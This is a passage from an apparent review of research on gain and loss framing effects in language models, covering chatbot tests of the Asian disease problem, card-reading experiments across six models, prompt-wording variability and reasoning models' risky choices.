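| Bard | March 2023 | Sure | Risky |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | August 2023 | Sure | Risky |
| GPT-4 | August 2023 | Sure | Risky |
| Bard | August 2023 | Sure | Sure |

Ten answers can show a little about the chatbots as a group. A model with no framing gap chooses the sure option with the same probability p in both frames, so it switches in the human direction, from the sure option in the gain frame to the gamble in the loss frame, with probability p(1 − p), which is at most one in four. If all five rows came from such models and were independent, four or more of these switches would occur less than 2% of the time, so some of these chatbots probably did shift with the wording.

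The ten answers show almost nothing about any single chatbot. If Bard chose the sure option 90% of the time in the gain frame and 40% in the loss frame in both months, it would switch in 54% of such tests and choose the sure option twice in 36%. A switch in March and none in August would therefore be unremarkable, though Talboy and Fuller treat the August answers as the behaviour of an updated model that had become consistent. The sure option also came first in both frames, so a model that always picked the first option would have answered exactly as Bard did in August. The March answer was also less definite than the table suggests, because Bard chose the gamble and then added that it might choose the certain deaths if it had to decide immediately.

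The models' written explanations are more informative than the tally of their choices. In the gain frame, GPT-4 calculated that both programmes save 200 people on average and chose the sure one, explaining that it guaranteed a result. In the loss frame, it calculated 400 expected deaths for both and chose the gamble, explaining that it might prevent every death. A model can therefore switch even after working out that the options have the same expected outcome. GPT-3.5's explanation in March wrongly described 400 certain deaths as worse than the gamble's worst case of 600. A model can produce the human pattern of choices while giving reasons that do not support them, so its reasons are poor evidence of how it chose.

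Each test began by telling the chatbot to imagine being a human without reference materials, and a chatbot that obeys may give the answer it expects from a person rather than its own. The gain-frame and loss-frame prompts also differed in more than how they described the outcomes. The loss-frame prompt, copied from an account of the experiment, mentioned "a second group of subjects" who received Programs C and D "instead of Programs A and B", with "all else the same", and didn't repeat the story of the outbreak. If the researchers cleared the conversation between frames, the chatbot had to choose without the story. If they didn't, it had already answered the gain frame when it saw the loss frame.

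### A medicine, an operation and a genetic test

The best-known result for GPT-3.5 does not come from the disease problem. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), Suri, Slater and colleagues deliberately avoided it because of the risk of contamination. They had seen a possible case with the Linda problem, where ChatGPT had been making a common human mistake by judging a detailed description more probable than a simpler one that includes it. The day after Suri described this in a widely read social-media post, ChatGPT answered correctly. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had used human feedback to correct the model, but they could not confirm it.

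Their framing question described a medicine tested on 100 patients. One version gave the result as 70 patients improving, and the other gave it as 30 not improving. ChatGPT rated the medicine 5 out of 7 in all 11 runs of the first version and 4 in all 11 runs of the second. About 80 people gave average ratings of 5.2 and 4.6. This is attribute framing, like the medicine ratings that Peng and colleagues collected from students, so it doesn't measure ChatGPT's attitude to risk.

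The effect was consistent, but a model that gives eleven identical answers could still give a different rating in up to about 24% of runs. ChatGPT was also asked how a hypothetical doctor would rate the medicine, because it objected that it could not imagine being one, while human participants imagined being the doctor themselves. If real doctors give lower ratings after reading about failures, ChatGPT's two answers could both have been accurate predictions.

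Psychologists often attribute framing effects to feelings such as loss aversion, which they assume a language model lacks. Suri and colleagues suggest that if a model shows the effect anyway, patterns in language may be enough to produce it, and might contribute to it in people as well. They also note that words might merely trigger the feelings that bias people, or that a model might form its own concepts that resemble human ones. Their experiment does not show which explanation is right, but it does establish that a system trained mainly on text can reproduce attribute framing. The question was written for the experiment, which makes it a better test than a textbook example.

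The largest framing effect reported for GPT-4 also comes from attribute framing. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (*NEJM AI*), asked GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro for medical recommendations. GPT-4 recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75% of answers when the description gave survival statistics and in 12% when it gave mortality statistics. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, compares this 63-point difference with a 34-point difference in earlier studies of physicians, and reports that Gemini showed no framing effect on the same case.

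The surgery case should be kept separate from the disease problem, although it seems closer to it than a rating does because recommending surgery is a decision. The wording changes only how one feature of one treatment, its survival rate, is described. The effect on risk-taking also differs: positive wording makes people avoid the gamble in the disease problem, but it made GPT-4 more willing to recommend an operation that might kill the patient. A simpler reading of the surgery result is that survival figures make surgery sound better, rather than that they change the model's willingness to take risks.

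Wang and Redelmeier's study had far more answers than the earlier ones. As Petrova describes, they had each model play 500 clinicians with different specialties, experience, gender and location, and each invented clinician answered both versions. The invented backgrounds made no significant difference, so GPT-4's result is unlikely to have depended on one persona. But the 500 clinicians were still one model answering one case in two wordings, and a second case might have shown a much smaller difference between the wordings.

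Li, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Cognitive Biases in Artificial Intelligence*, tested two later models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek. They wrote a scenario about whether to have a genetic test and made 20%, 50% or 80% of the information about it positive. Both models leaned more towards the test when more of the information was positive, and the order of the information made no significant difference. Li and colleagues call this a framing effect. But changing the share of positive information changes the reasons for having the test, and a sensible adviser should respond to that. The result concerns how models weigh favourable and unfavourable points, so it isn't evidence for or against the models choosing differently when the disease problem is reworded, because there the facts stay the same.

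### Why the early results are hard to build on

Most of these experiments used a single wording for each frame, and small details unrelated to the frame could change a model's answer. While preparing a different experiment, Suri and colleagues asked ChatGPT to guess how many books a bartender owned. When they placed him in Boston, ChatGPT mentioned the city's many universities, so they chose Memphis instead. A difference in answers between two frames may therefore come partly from an incidental phrase in one of the prompts. Jones and Steinhardt's 704 prompts vary the numbers but use only one sentence pattern per frame, so they also don't show how a paraphrase would affect the answers.

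Another difficulty is that companies changed their chatbots without changing the names, and Talboy and Fuller recorded the product and the month but no exact version. On a question about breast-cancer screening, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 calculated the correct 7.7% in March and estimated 40–50% in August. Each result is a single answer, so the difference could come from a change in the model or from ordinary variation between runs. Repeating the March test could settle this only if the same version is still available. A claim that "GPT-3.5 shows the framing effect" therefore refers to several systems, and the evidence for it comes from different tasks.

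None of these studies both kept the structure of the Asian disease problem and ruled out the influence of its published text. Talboy and Fuller used the 1981 problem and accepted that it was almost certainly in the chatbots' training data. Suri and colleagues avoided that risk by writing a new question, but it no longer involved a sure option and a gamble. Jones and Steinhardt came closest by changing the numbers, which revealed a pattern not described in textbooks, but they kept the deadly disease and the familiar phrases about people who will be saved or will die. A difference between the two framings in a variant with a new scenario would have been stronger evidence than any of these results, but researchers only ran such tests for contamination later.

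## Repeated trials on conversational models of 2024 to 2026

The early experiments recorded only a few answers or used a single sentence pattern per frame. Chandramouli and Gernand instead collected 11,519 choices from six conversational models, across four topics and several wordings. All six models chose the sure option more often in the gain frame than in the loss frame, as people do. The size of this gap varied greatly with the model, the topic, the exact wording and the other text the model was given before choosing.

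Three of the models are OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, in versions dated July 2024 to April 2025. The others are Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The prompt told the model that it was a participant in a decision-making study and asked for only the letter A or B. This may lead a model to imitate a participant's answer, as may Talboy and Fuller's instruction to imagine being human. Gemini can work through a problem before it answers, but the researchers switched this off. They tested no reasoning models. Ge and colleagues, using their own gain and loss versions, found such models much less sensitive to the wording than conversational ones.

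### Why each topic needs both frames

The four topics are an outbreak that affects 600 people, a $600,000 reserve fund at risk, a storm approaching 600 pieces of municipal equipment, and a wildfire near 600 hectares of protected forest. The sure option keeps a third of what is at risk, and the gamble keeps either all of it or none.

For the outbreak and the storm, the gamble has a one-in-three chance of success, so both options have the same average outcome, as in the 1981 problem. For the fund and the wildfire, the prompt gives the chance only as plausibly between 10% and 50%. The wildfire gamble saves between 60 and 300 hectares on average, or 180 at the middle of the range, compared with 200 for the sure option. A model could reasonably prefer either option, depending on what chance it assumes. A model that changed its choice with the wording would still be inconsistent, because the range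 is the same in both frames.

In the original versions, the outbreak and the fund were described only in terms of gains, and the storm and the wildfire only in terms of losses, so a preference about topics could be mistaken for a framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore added a mirrored version of each topic, with the same facts in the opposite frame. In the outbreak, for example, "200 people are saved for certain" became "400 people will die for certain".

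Suppose the gain wording raises the share of sure choices by w points. Suppose also that the model picks the sure option t points more often for outbreaks and funds than for storms and wildfires, whatever the wording. The framing gaps are then

- original versions: w + t
- mirrored versions: w − t
- average of the two: w.

The original versions alone cannot separate w from t. A positive t makes the effect of the wording look larger than it is, and a negative t can hide it completely. Averaging the two halves removes t. If the wording matters more for some topics than others, the result is its average effect over the four topics.

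When given no other text, each model showed a gap of at least 23 points in both the original and mirrored halves. The choice of topics therefore cannot explain the effect.

### Choices without extra information

The table combines the original and mirrored versions, with 120 runs per frame for each model.

| Model | Sure option, gain frame | Sure option, loss frame | Framing gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
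| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 70 to 85 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 59 to 77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 52 to 70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 49 to 69 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 32 to 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 18 to 36 |

The first four models in the table show a preference reversal. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose the sure option most of the time in the loss frame.

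Only Gemini's gap falls within the 20 to 35 points usual in people, although the interval for GPT-4o overlaps that range. The other four gaps are larger than the one Tversky and Kahneman found in 1981. The human figures come mostly from problems about lives, while the model figures also cover money, equipment and forest. This probably doesn't explain the difference, because the gap in people stayed about the usual size when DeKay and colleagues varied what was at stake.

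In the gain frame, every model chose the sure option at least 83% of the time, compared with 63% to 74% for people in the experiments described earlier. In the loss frame, the models chose the sure option between 5% and 70% of the time. The size of the gap between frames therefore varies mainly with how often a model gambles when the problem mentions losses.

Only one of the four topics, the outbreak, concerns human lives. The paper breaks down its results by topic only for runs in which the model could read extra information, so it gives no outbreak gap directly comparable to the 1981 result. For Llama 4 Maverick, the totals still imply a minimum gap. It chose the sure option in 101 of 120 gain-frame runs and 6 of 120 loss-frame runs, with 30 runs per frame about the outbreak. Even if all 19 gain-frame gambles and all 6 loss-frame sure choices came from the outbreak runs, it would have chosen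 the sure option in 11 of 30 of those runs in the gain frame and 6 of 30 in the loss frame, a gap of 17 percentage points. The totals for the other five models are compatible with no outbreak gap, though their results with extra information make that unlikely.

### Letting the models read more

Models used for real decisions often gather information before they answer, so Chandramouli and Gernand repeated the test with seven information cards. The cards covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected, and each had a line about each option. The model saw the cards' names, chose which to read, up to a limit of two, three or four, and then picked an option. It nearly always read as many cards as the limit allowed.

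The table gives the framing gap at each limit.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Of the 18 gaps with cards, 17 were smaller than the same model's gap without them. Only two, GPT-4.1's with four cards and Qwen3's with two, counted as negligible under the researchers' 10-point rule.

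GPT-4o-mini is the exception. Its gap fell with two cards, then rose by 30 points between two cards and four, ending above where it started. Almost all of the rise came from the loss frame, where its share of sure choices fell from 60% to 38% and then 34%. The paper doesn't explain the rise. One possible cause is the benefits card, the only one that mentions an advantage of the gamble. GPT-4o-mini opened it in 41% of runs at the two-card limit and 86% at the four-card limit. But GPT-4.1 opened the same card in 12% and then 82% of runs, and its gap shrank, so the card can't be the whole explanation unless the two models respond to it very differently.

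The cards were not neutral, so the smaller gaps may not show that giving a model plenty of background reduces the framing effect. In the outbreak scenario, the gamble takes effect about two weeks late, has unknown side effects if used on everybody, and exposes the whole population. The sure option works immediately and has mild, well-documented side effects. A model that switches to the sure option after reading this may simply have good reasons to do so.

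Such reasons shrink the gap even if the wording matters as much as before, because the share of sure choices in the gain frame is already near 100% and can rise only slightly. Suppose a model chooses the sure option 95% of the time in the gain frame and 40% in the loss frame. The gap is 55 points, and the odds of a sure choice are 19 to 1 and 0.67 to 1. If the cards multiply both odds by 20, the percentages become 99.7% and 93%, and the gap falls to 7 points, but the loss wording still divides the odds by about 28.

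Something like this seems to have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chandramouli and Gernand also estimated the effect of the wording on the odds, using every version of the scenarios, including paraphrases. Across these versions, Gemini's gap fell from about 30 points without cards to about 8 with four, but the loss wording divided the estimated odds of a sure choice by about eight in both cases. The four-card estimate is imprecise, so the effect may still have weakened moderately. Qwen3 with two cards is better evidence of a real reduction, because the wording had no detectable effect on its odds either. With four cards, that effect had clearly returned.

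Two other features of the experiment could have reduced the gaps:

- The cards contain both kinds of wording. The outbreak's benefits card mentions the 200 people saved, and its worst-case card mentions the 400 who are not. A model that opens both has a fuller description of the sure option than either frame provides, much like the people in Druckman's experiment who read both numbers and showed no framing effect.
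- The format changes. Without cards, the model answers immediately, but with cards it first makes a separate choice of what to read. Some of the drop between no cards and two could come from this extra step.

A fairer test would use cards that favour the two options equally, and include a condition in which the model goes through the same two steps with cards that contain no useful information.

### The outbreak is the exception for two models

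For runs with cards, the paper gives the number of sure choices in each topic and frame. The table shows the gaps calculated from these counts, combining the two-, three- and four-card limits. Each topic had 90 runs per frame, except that GPT-4o had 89 loss-frame runs about the fund.

| Model | Outbreak | Reserve fund | Storm | Wildfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
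| Qwen3 235B | 16 | −1 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 2 | 19 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49 | 12 | 47 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53 | 79 | 40 | 42 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were almost unaffected by the wording unless people's lives were at stake. When the sure option was described as 400 people dying, GPT-4.1 chose it in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%. In every other combination of topic and frame, both chose the sure option at least 96% of the time. Neither model's preference reversed on the outbreak problem here, since both still chose the sure option in most runs. GPT-4o-mini's preference did reverse, with its choice of the sure option falling from 98% to 44% when the outcomes were described as deaths.

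The original versions alone would not have shown this. They put the outbreak only in the gain frame, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had gaps of 0 to 2 points on them at every card limit. On the mirrored versions with two cards, the gaps were 22 and 29 points. The results also depend on how the researchers average the answers. Their written analysis plan counted the paraphrases, which exist only for the original versions, and so gave those versions three times the weight. With that weighting, GPT-4.1's gap is negligible from two cards upwards and GPT-4o's from three. When each topic has equal weight in both frames, GPT-4.1's gap is negligible only at four cards and GPT-4o's never is.

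The outbreak may differ from the other topics because it resembles the familiar textbook problem or because it is the only one that involves deaths. The study did not separate these explanations. The two outbreak versions also may not describe the same outcomes. In the introduction, the outbreak will "affect" 600 people, whereas in Tversky and Kahneman's the disease would kill them. A reader of the gain version could suppose that people who aren't saved fall ill and recover, but the loss version rules this out by stating that 400 people will die. On that reading, the stakes are higher in the loss frame, and a change of choice would not violate description invariance. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that the versions may not read as exact complements. Using "kill" in the introduction would remove most of the ambiguity.

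GPT-4o-mini's 79-point gap on the reserve fund matters for a different reason, because the two options there can preserve different amounts on average. If the gamble's chance of success is 30%, the middle of the stated range, it preserves $180,000 on average, while the sure option preserves $200,000. Moving 79% of choices from the sure option to the gamble then costs about 0.79 × $20,000 = $15,800 on average. The true chance is unknown, and at 50% the same switch would be profitable. But the prompt gave the same range of chances in both frames, so mentioning losses added no reason to switch.

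### A comparison with students

The researchers also gave the four original scenarios to 198 Penn State students, who could open up to four of the same cards. Unlike the models, the students opened the cards one at a time and could stop at any point.

| Cards opened | Sure option, gain frame | Sure option, loss frame | Framing gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 69% | 49% | 19 | 8 to 30 |
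| 2 or 3 | 66% | 70% | −4 | −18 to 12 |
| 4 | 67% | 61% | 6 | −6 to 17 |

These results don't establish that reading more protects people from the framing effect, because the students chose how much to read, and those who opened more cards may have been more interested or less tired. The students also answered the gain scenarios first and the loss scenarios last. They opened all four cards in 54% of the gain decisions but only 34% of the loss decisions, which suggests that many were losing patience. The evidence that the gap depends on the number of cards is also weak, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.06 from two reasonable methods.

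Ignoring the cards avoids the problem that some students chose to read more than others. Over all 792 decisions, the students chose the sure option 67% of the time in the gain scenarios and 56% in the loss scenarios, a gap of 11 points. This gap still doesn't isolate the effect of framing, because the students never saw the mirrored versions. The outbreak and fund scenarios always came first and were always worded as gains, so the gap combines the effects of wording, topic and order. The same design would have hidden nearly all of GPT-4.1's remaining sensitivity to the outbreak wording, and it could just as easily hide or exaggerate an effect in people.

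### How much the exact sentences matter

Each original scenario also had two paraphrases with the same numbers, options and frame. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model not among those tested, wrote the paraphrases, and the first author read them. The changes are small; for example, "400 units are lost for certain" became "400 units will definitely be lost" in one paraphrase and "exactly 400 units will be lost for certain" in the other.

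When the models had no cards, the gap still varied between the three wordings by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Some variation is inevitable with 60 runs per frame. If a model always chooses the sure option in the gain frame and does so half the time in the loss frame, the standard error of its gap is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.065, or 6.5 points.

The measured gaps for three wordings with the same true gap would then typically differ by about 11 points between the highest and lowest. Chance could easily produce a spread of 7 points, but not one of 50. A researcher who had used a different wording on the model with the 50-point spread would have published a very different number.

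With cards, the spread was at most 12 points for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3, and up to 20 for Gemini, but still 35 to 48 for GPT-4o-mini. On one set of sentences, GPT-4o-mini's gap rose from 36 to 66 points as it read more cards. With the paraphrases included, it rose from 32 to 58.

The mirrored versions had no paraphrases. The finding about GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o therefore depends on one sentence about 400 deaths and the gamble paired with it. Another wording, such as "400 residents will not survive", might give a different result.

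Answers vary by chance between runs and also vary with the wording of the prompt, and these two sources of error need different remedies. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who take one output per prompt can mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt. Talboy and Fuller's ten chatbot answers have this weakness. The paper recommends sampling each prompt repeatedly and estimating separately how much of the variation comes from the prompt, the model and chance. Its experiments concern creative tasks, but the reasoning applies equally to a choice between two programmes.

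Extra runs cannot replace extra wordings. If a study uses k wordings and a total of N runs per frame, the standard error of its average gap is roughly

√(σ²/k + s²/N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true gap between wordings and s²/N is the variance due to chance. Suppose σ is 15 points and chance alone gives a standard error of 6.5 points at 60 runs. One wording with 60 runs per frame then has a standard error of about 16 points. Raising the number of runs to 6,000 reduces this only to 15, while dividing the original 60 runs among three wordings reduces it to 11.

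The confidence intervals in the tables above mostly leave out the variation between wordings, so they understate the uncertainty about how the models respond to losses in general.

### Larger tests of other kinds of framing

Several projects have tested far more models or scenarios and also report framing effects, but on tasks unlike the disease problem.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 1,000 tests for each of 30 biases, set in 200 management situations, and gave them to 20 models. In the framing tests, models answer on a rating scale instead of choosing between a sure option and a gamble. The score is usually the difference between a model's two answers divided by the larger one. The average framing score was 0.41, among the highest of the 30 biases, while a baseline that answered at random scored 0.01.

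A score of 0.41 is roughly what a model gets by answering 5 in one version and 3 in the other. The score can't be converted into a framing gap, partly because the same difference produces a higher score when the answers are low. Answers of 2 and 1 score 0.50, but answers of 7 and 6 score 0.14. The evidence that models respond to wording is still strong because the tests cover so many situations. Malberg and colleagues also let each model reason freely before it chose an answer, so the effect doesn't depend on forcing an immediate reply.

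GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which appear in both this study and the card experiment, scored similarly on the management tests (0.48 and 0.43). On the four risky choices, GPT-4o-mini had the larger gap without cards, and with four cards its gap was 66 points, compared with 6 for GPT-4o. A model's sensitivity on one kind of framing task therefore poorly predicts its sensitivity on another.

Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) are also often cited for framing effects in models. Malberg and colleagues describe the Echterhoff framework as limited to five biases and a single scenario, student admissions, so it does not test the disease problem. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025), which builds on that framework, illustrates framing with a model that plays an admissions officer. The model reads the same student profile twice, once with a question about admitting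 the student and once with a question about rejecting them. Neither decision involves a gamble. A model that tends to agree with whatever a question proposes would admit more students under the first question than under the second, without having any particular attitude to gains or losses.

*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) is larger still, with more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models to scenarios that its researchers wrote with psychologists. The models gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. That range combines eight biases, so it doesn't show how often framing in particular changed an answer. More specific prompts reduced bias by up to 14.9%.

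Zhang and colleagues tested the advice given by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their prompts described a person considering a step such as a medical treatment or an investment, and stated either a 60% chance that it would lead to a good outcome or a 40% chance that it would not. Other versions used different probabilities. The models had to recommend yes, no or uncertain. The wording changed the recommendation in 32.41% of cases but reversed it between yes and no in only 0.63%. Most of the changes were from uncertain with the gain wording to no with the loss wording. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63% of cases, compared with 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never reversed one. The disease problem has no uncertain option, so a similar effect there could appear as a switch between programmes. In a follow-up with three of the models,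 stating both probabilities in the same sentence cut the rate of change from 34% to about 7%, roughly the rate at which recommendations changed when the same wording was repeated.

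## Models trained to reason

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, so one might expect it to detect that the two wordings of the disease problem describe the same programmes. Chandramouli and Gernand left such models out of their experiment because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to gain and loss framing. But Ge and colleagues tested the reflection effect, in which the outcomes themselves change, so their result doesn't show how reasoning models respond when only the wording changes.

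The main gap in the evidence is that nobody seems to have published a test of the disease problem on the same model with its thinking step on and off. Bose gave the problem to one reasoning model, gpt-oss-120B, whose choices shifted with the wording only when it was told that it was in a framing study. The other evidence comes from money gambles, invented crises and management questions.

### Twenty models and three pairs of gambles

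Ge and colleagues tested seven frontier models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and 13 open models. Six of the open models were intermediate training stages of Olmo 3, a family from the Allen Institute for AI. They gave every model three pairs of options, including the earlier example with 5,000 and 3,500, and worded each pair once as gains and once as losses.

| Option A | Option B | Average payoff, A and B | Better option as gains | Better option as losses |
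|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 | A | B |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | B | A |

Only the second pair contains a sure option.

The researchers presented each pair in both orders and with three levels of requested explanation. They either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from those odds. This made 324 questions per model, each asked ten times. Only 36 of the 324 questions stated the odds, as the disease problem does.

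Ge and colleagues compared the models with 360 Americans, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, who answered six questions each. They also compared the models with an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff.

Among the frontier models, the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose much as the payoff maximiser would, with correlations of 0.86 to 1 across the questions. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) all had correlations below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with the human choices. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the payoff maximiser's, which Ge and colleagues think is probably because they used gambles that bring out people's departures from maximising.

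Whether the problem presented gains or losses, and which option came first, also had almost no effect on the reasoning models' choices, but both strongly affected the conversational models. People were less sensitive to the difference between gains and losses than the conversational models, which surprised the researchers. When lists of past payoffs replaced the stated odds, the conversational models' choices moved much further from the payoff maximiser's, while those of the frontier reasoning models changed only moderately.

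### What earns a high consistency score

The finding about gains and losses depends on the frame-consistency measure described earlier:

1 − the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

A model that switches options whenever the outcomes are described as losses instead of gains scores 1, so a reasoning model that looks insensitive to framing may be switching every time.

The table shows how often five simple choosers would take the certain 3,500 in each version of the second pair, and how they would score.

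| Chooser | p(gain) | p(loss) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the better average payoff | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plays safe with gains and gambles with losses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always takes the certain amount | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks the first option, here the certain one | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row matters for the conversational models because the order of the options strongly influenced their choices. If the score compares gains with losses separately for each order, as the formula implies, a model that tends to pick the first option will score lower even if it ignores whether outcomes are described as gains or losses. Some of the models' apparent sensitivity to gains and losses may therefore be due to the order of the options.

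The comparison with people has a similar weakness, because a group that splits almost evenly scores well whatever the reason for the split. If half the group takes each option in the loss version, the score can't fall below 0.5, whereas a model that answers each version consistently can score 0. When Ge and colleagues fitted a formal model to the human choices, the result for losses was close to a coin toss, although the estimate was very uncertain. The human score is therefore poor evidence that people are less affected by framing than conversational models.

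### Why a tie is harder to predict

Every question that Ge and colleagues asked has a best answer for a payoff maximiser, but the two options in the disease problem have the same expected number of survivors, so the wording could determine the choice even for a model that handles the money gambles perfectly.

An extension of the rule that Ge and colleagues fitted to the choices illustrates this. Suppose the probability of choosing the sure option is

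1 / (1 + e^−(βD + f)),

where D is the number of extra lives the sure option saves on average, β is how strongly the model responds to that number, and f is a push from the wording. Ge and colleagues' rule has no f. Let β be 0.1, and let f be 2 in the gain frame and −2 in the loss frame. If the sure option saves 50 more lives on average, the model chooses it 99.9% of the time in the gain frame and 95% in the loss frame, a gap of 5 points. If the options tie, the percentages are 88% and 12%, a gap of 76 points. The push from the wording is the same in both cases.

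The money gambles do not even show the direction of the effect. Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory to each model's choices in two ways, and the two fits for GPT-5.1 differ. In the main fit, the value of an amount x is x^0.87, so each further gain or loss counts for a little less, as in people. In the alternative, it is x^1.33, so each further one counts for more. The fits also weight probabilities differently. Both match GPT-5.1's answers to the stated-odds questions almost perfectly, and both predict that it will pick the option with the better average payoff in all three pairs, for gains and for losses.

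They make opposite predictions for the disease problem. In the table, 600 lives have a value of 1, and the model is assumed to treat "saved" as a gain and "die" as a loss.

| Description of the chooser | Gain frame, sure and risky | Loss frame, sure and risky | Predicted choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fit for GPT-5.1 | 0.38 and 0.35 | −0.70 and −0.62 | Sure, then risky |
| Alternative fit for GPT-5.1 | 0.23 and 0.30 | −0.58 and −0.68 | Risky, then sure |
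| Pure payoff maximiser | 0.33 and 0.33 | −0.67 and −0.67 | No preference |

The first row shows the preference reversal found in humans, and the second shows the opposite effect. Ge and colleagues warn that their fitted numbers are hard to determine precisely and should serve only as rough summaries. GPT-5.1's near-perfect record on the gambles is compatible with any of the three rows.

### Which part of the training matters

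Reasoning and conversational models from different companies differ in many ways, so Ge and colleagues also compared related open models. The table gives each model's decisiveness, a fitted number that measures how reliably the model picks the option it values more. A value near zero means the model chooses almost at random, and the highest value allowed was 1,000.

| Related models | Gains, conversational and reasoning | Losses, conversational and reasoning |
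|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and its mathematics version | 57 and 1,000 | 0.01 and 403 |
| Qwen3 30B, Instruct and Thinking | 56 and 726 | 0.01 and 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Instruct and Think | 215 and 1,000 | 121 and 1,000 |

All three comparisons found a difference in the same direction. The reasoning versions' choices were also much closer to the payoff maximiser's, so Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups. This is plausible for gambles that a model can solve by multiplying two numbers, but it explains less about a tied choice, where multiplication gives both options the same value.

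Ge and colleagues also examined Olmo 3 at successive stages of training. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Later stages train it on preferences between answers and on feedback about its results. With stated odds, the Think and Instruct versions already differed after the first stage, and the later stages changed little. Ge and colleagues therefore hypothesize that the two kinds of model diverge during supervised fine-tuning. The hypothesis fits less well with lists of past payoffs, where the smaller Think model changed considerably during the later stages.

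According to the paper's appendix, fine-tuning of the Instruct version of Olmo 3 7B started from the Think version. If so, the Instruct version had already learned to reason like the Think version, and further fine-tuning on other examples moved it away from maximising payoffs. Mathematical training may therefore be necessary for a model to maximise payoffs, but not enough to keep it doing so after further fine-tuning.

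Asking for a one-sentence explanation also moved most models' choices closer to those of the payoff maximiser. Asking for a brief mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back, perhaps because, as Ge and colleagues suggest, it makes a conversational model wordier without improving its reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the maximiser with either request. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted as the conversational models did, and two open reasoning models shifted when asked for a mathematical explanation.

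The prompt asked for the letter A or B "plus" an explanation, so a model may have written its choice first. An explanation written after the choice can't influence it, although the request for one might. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate answers that began with the choice from those that began with the explanation. They also measured how closely the models matched the payoff maximiser, so these results don't show whether asking for reasons would reduce a framing gap in the disease problem.

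### Tied options with thinking on and off

*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) comes closer to the missing experiment because the options in its scenarios have the same expected value. Payne tested five models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking. Each model chose between a guaranteed half-point, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points. The points stood for territory, market share or a lead in a championship game, for example. Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 for risk and subtracted the average in the gain version from the average in the loss version. A positive number means the model took more risk in the loss version, as people do.

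| Scenario | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 1.80 | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Border dispute | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Maritime crisis | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Border dispute in French | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Trade route | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Business merger | 0.08 | −0.24 | 0.08 |
| Career change | −0.56 | −0.60 | −0.48 |

With 25 runs per version, thinking made little difference to Claude's choices except in the merger scenario. Payne found no systematic difference between the models that reasoned first and those that didn't.

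Payne's two versions of the championship game describe different situations. In the gain version the score is level with two minutes left, and in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A coach may reasonably take more risk when losing, so choosing differently in the two versions doesn't violate description invariance. The experiment shows that a model trained to reason still responds to its circumstances.

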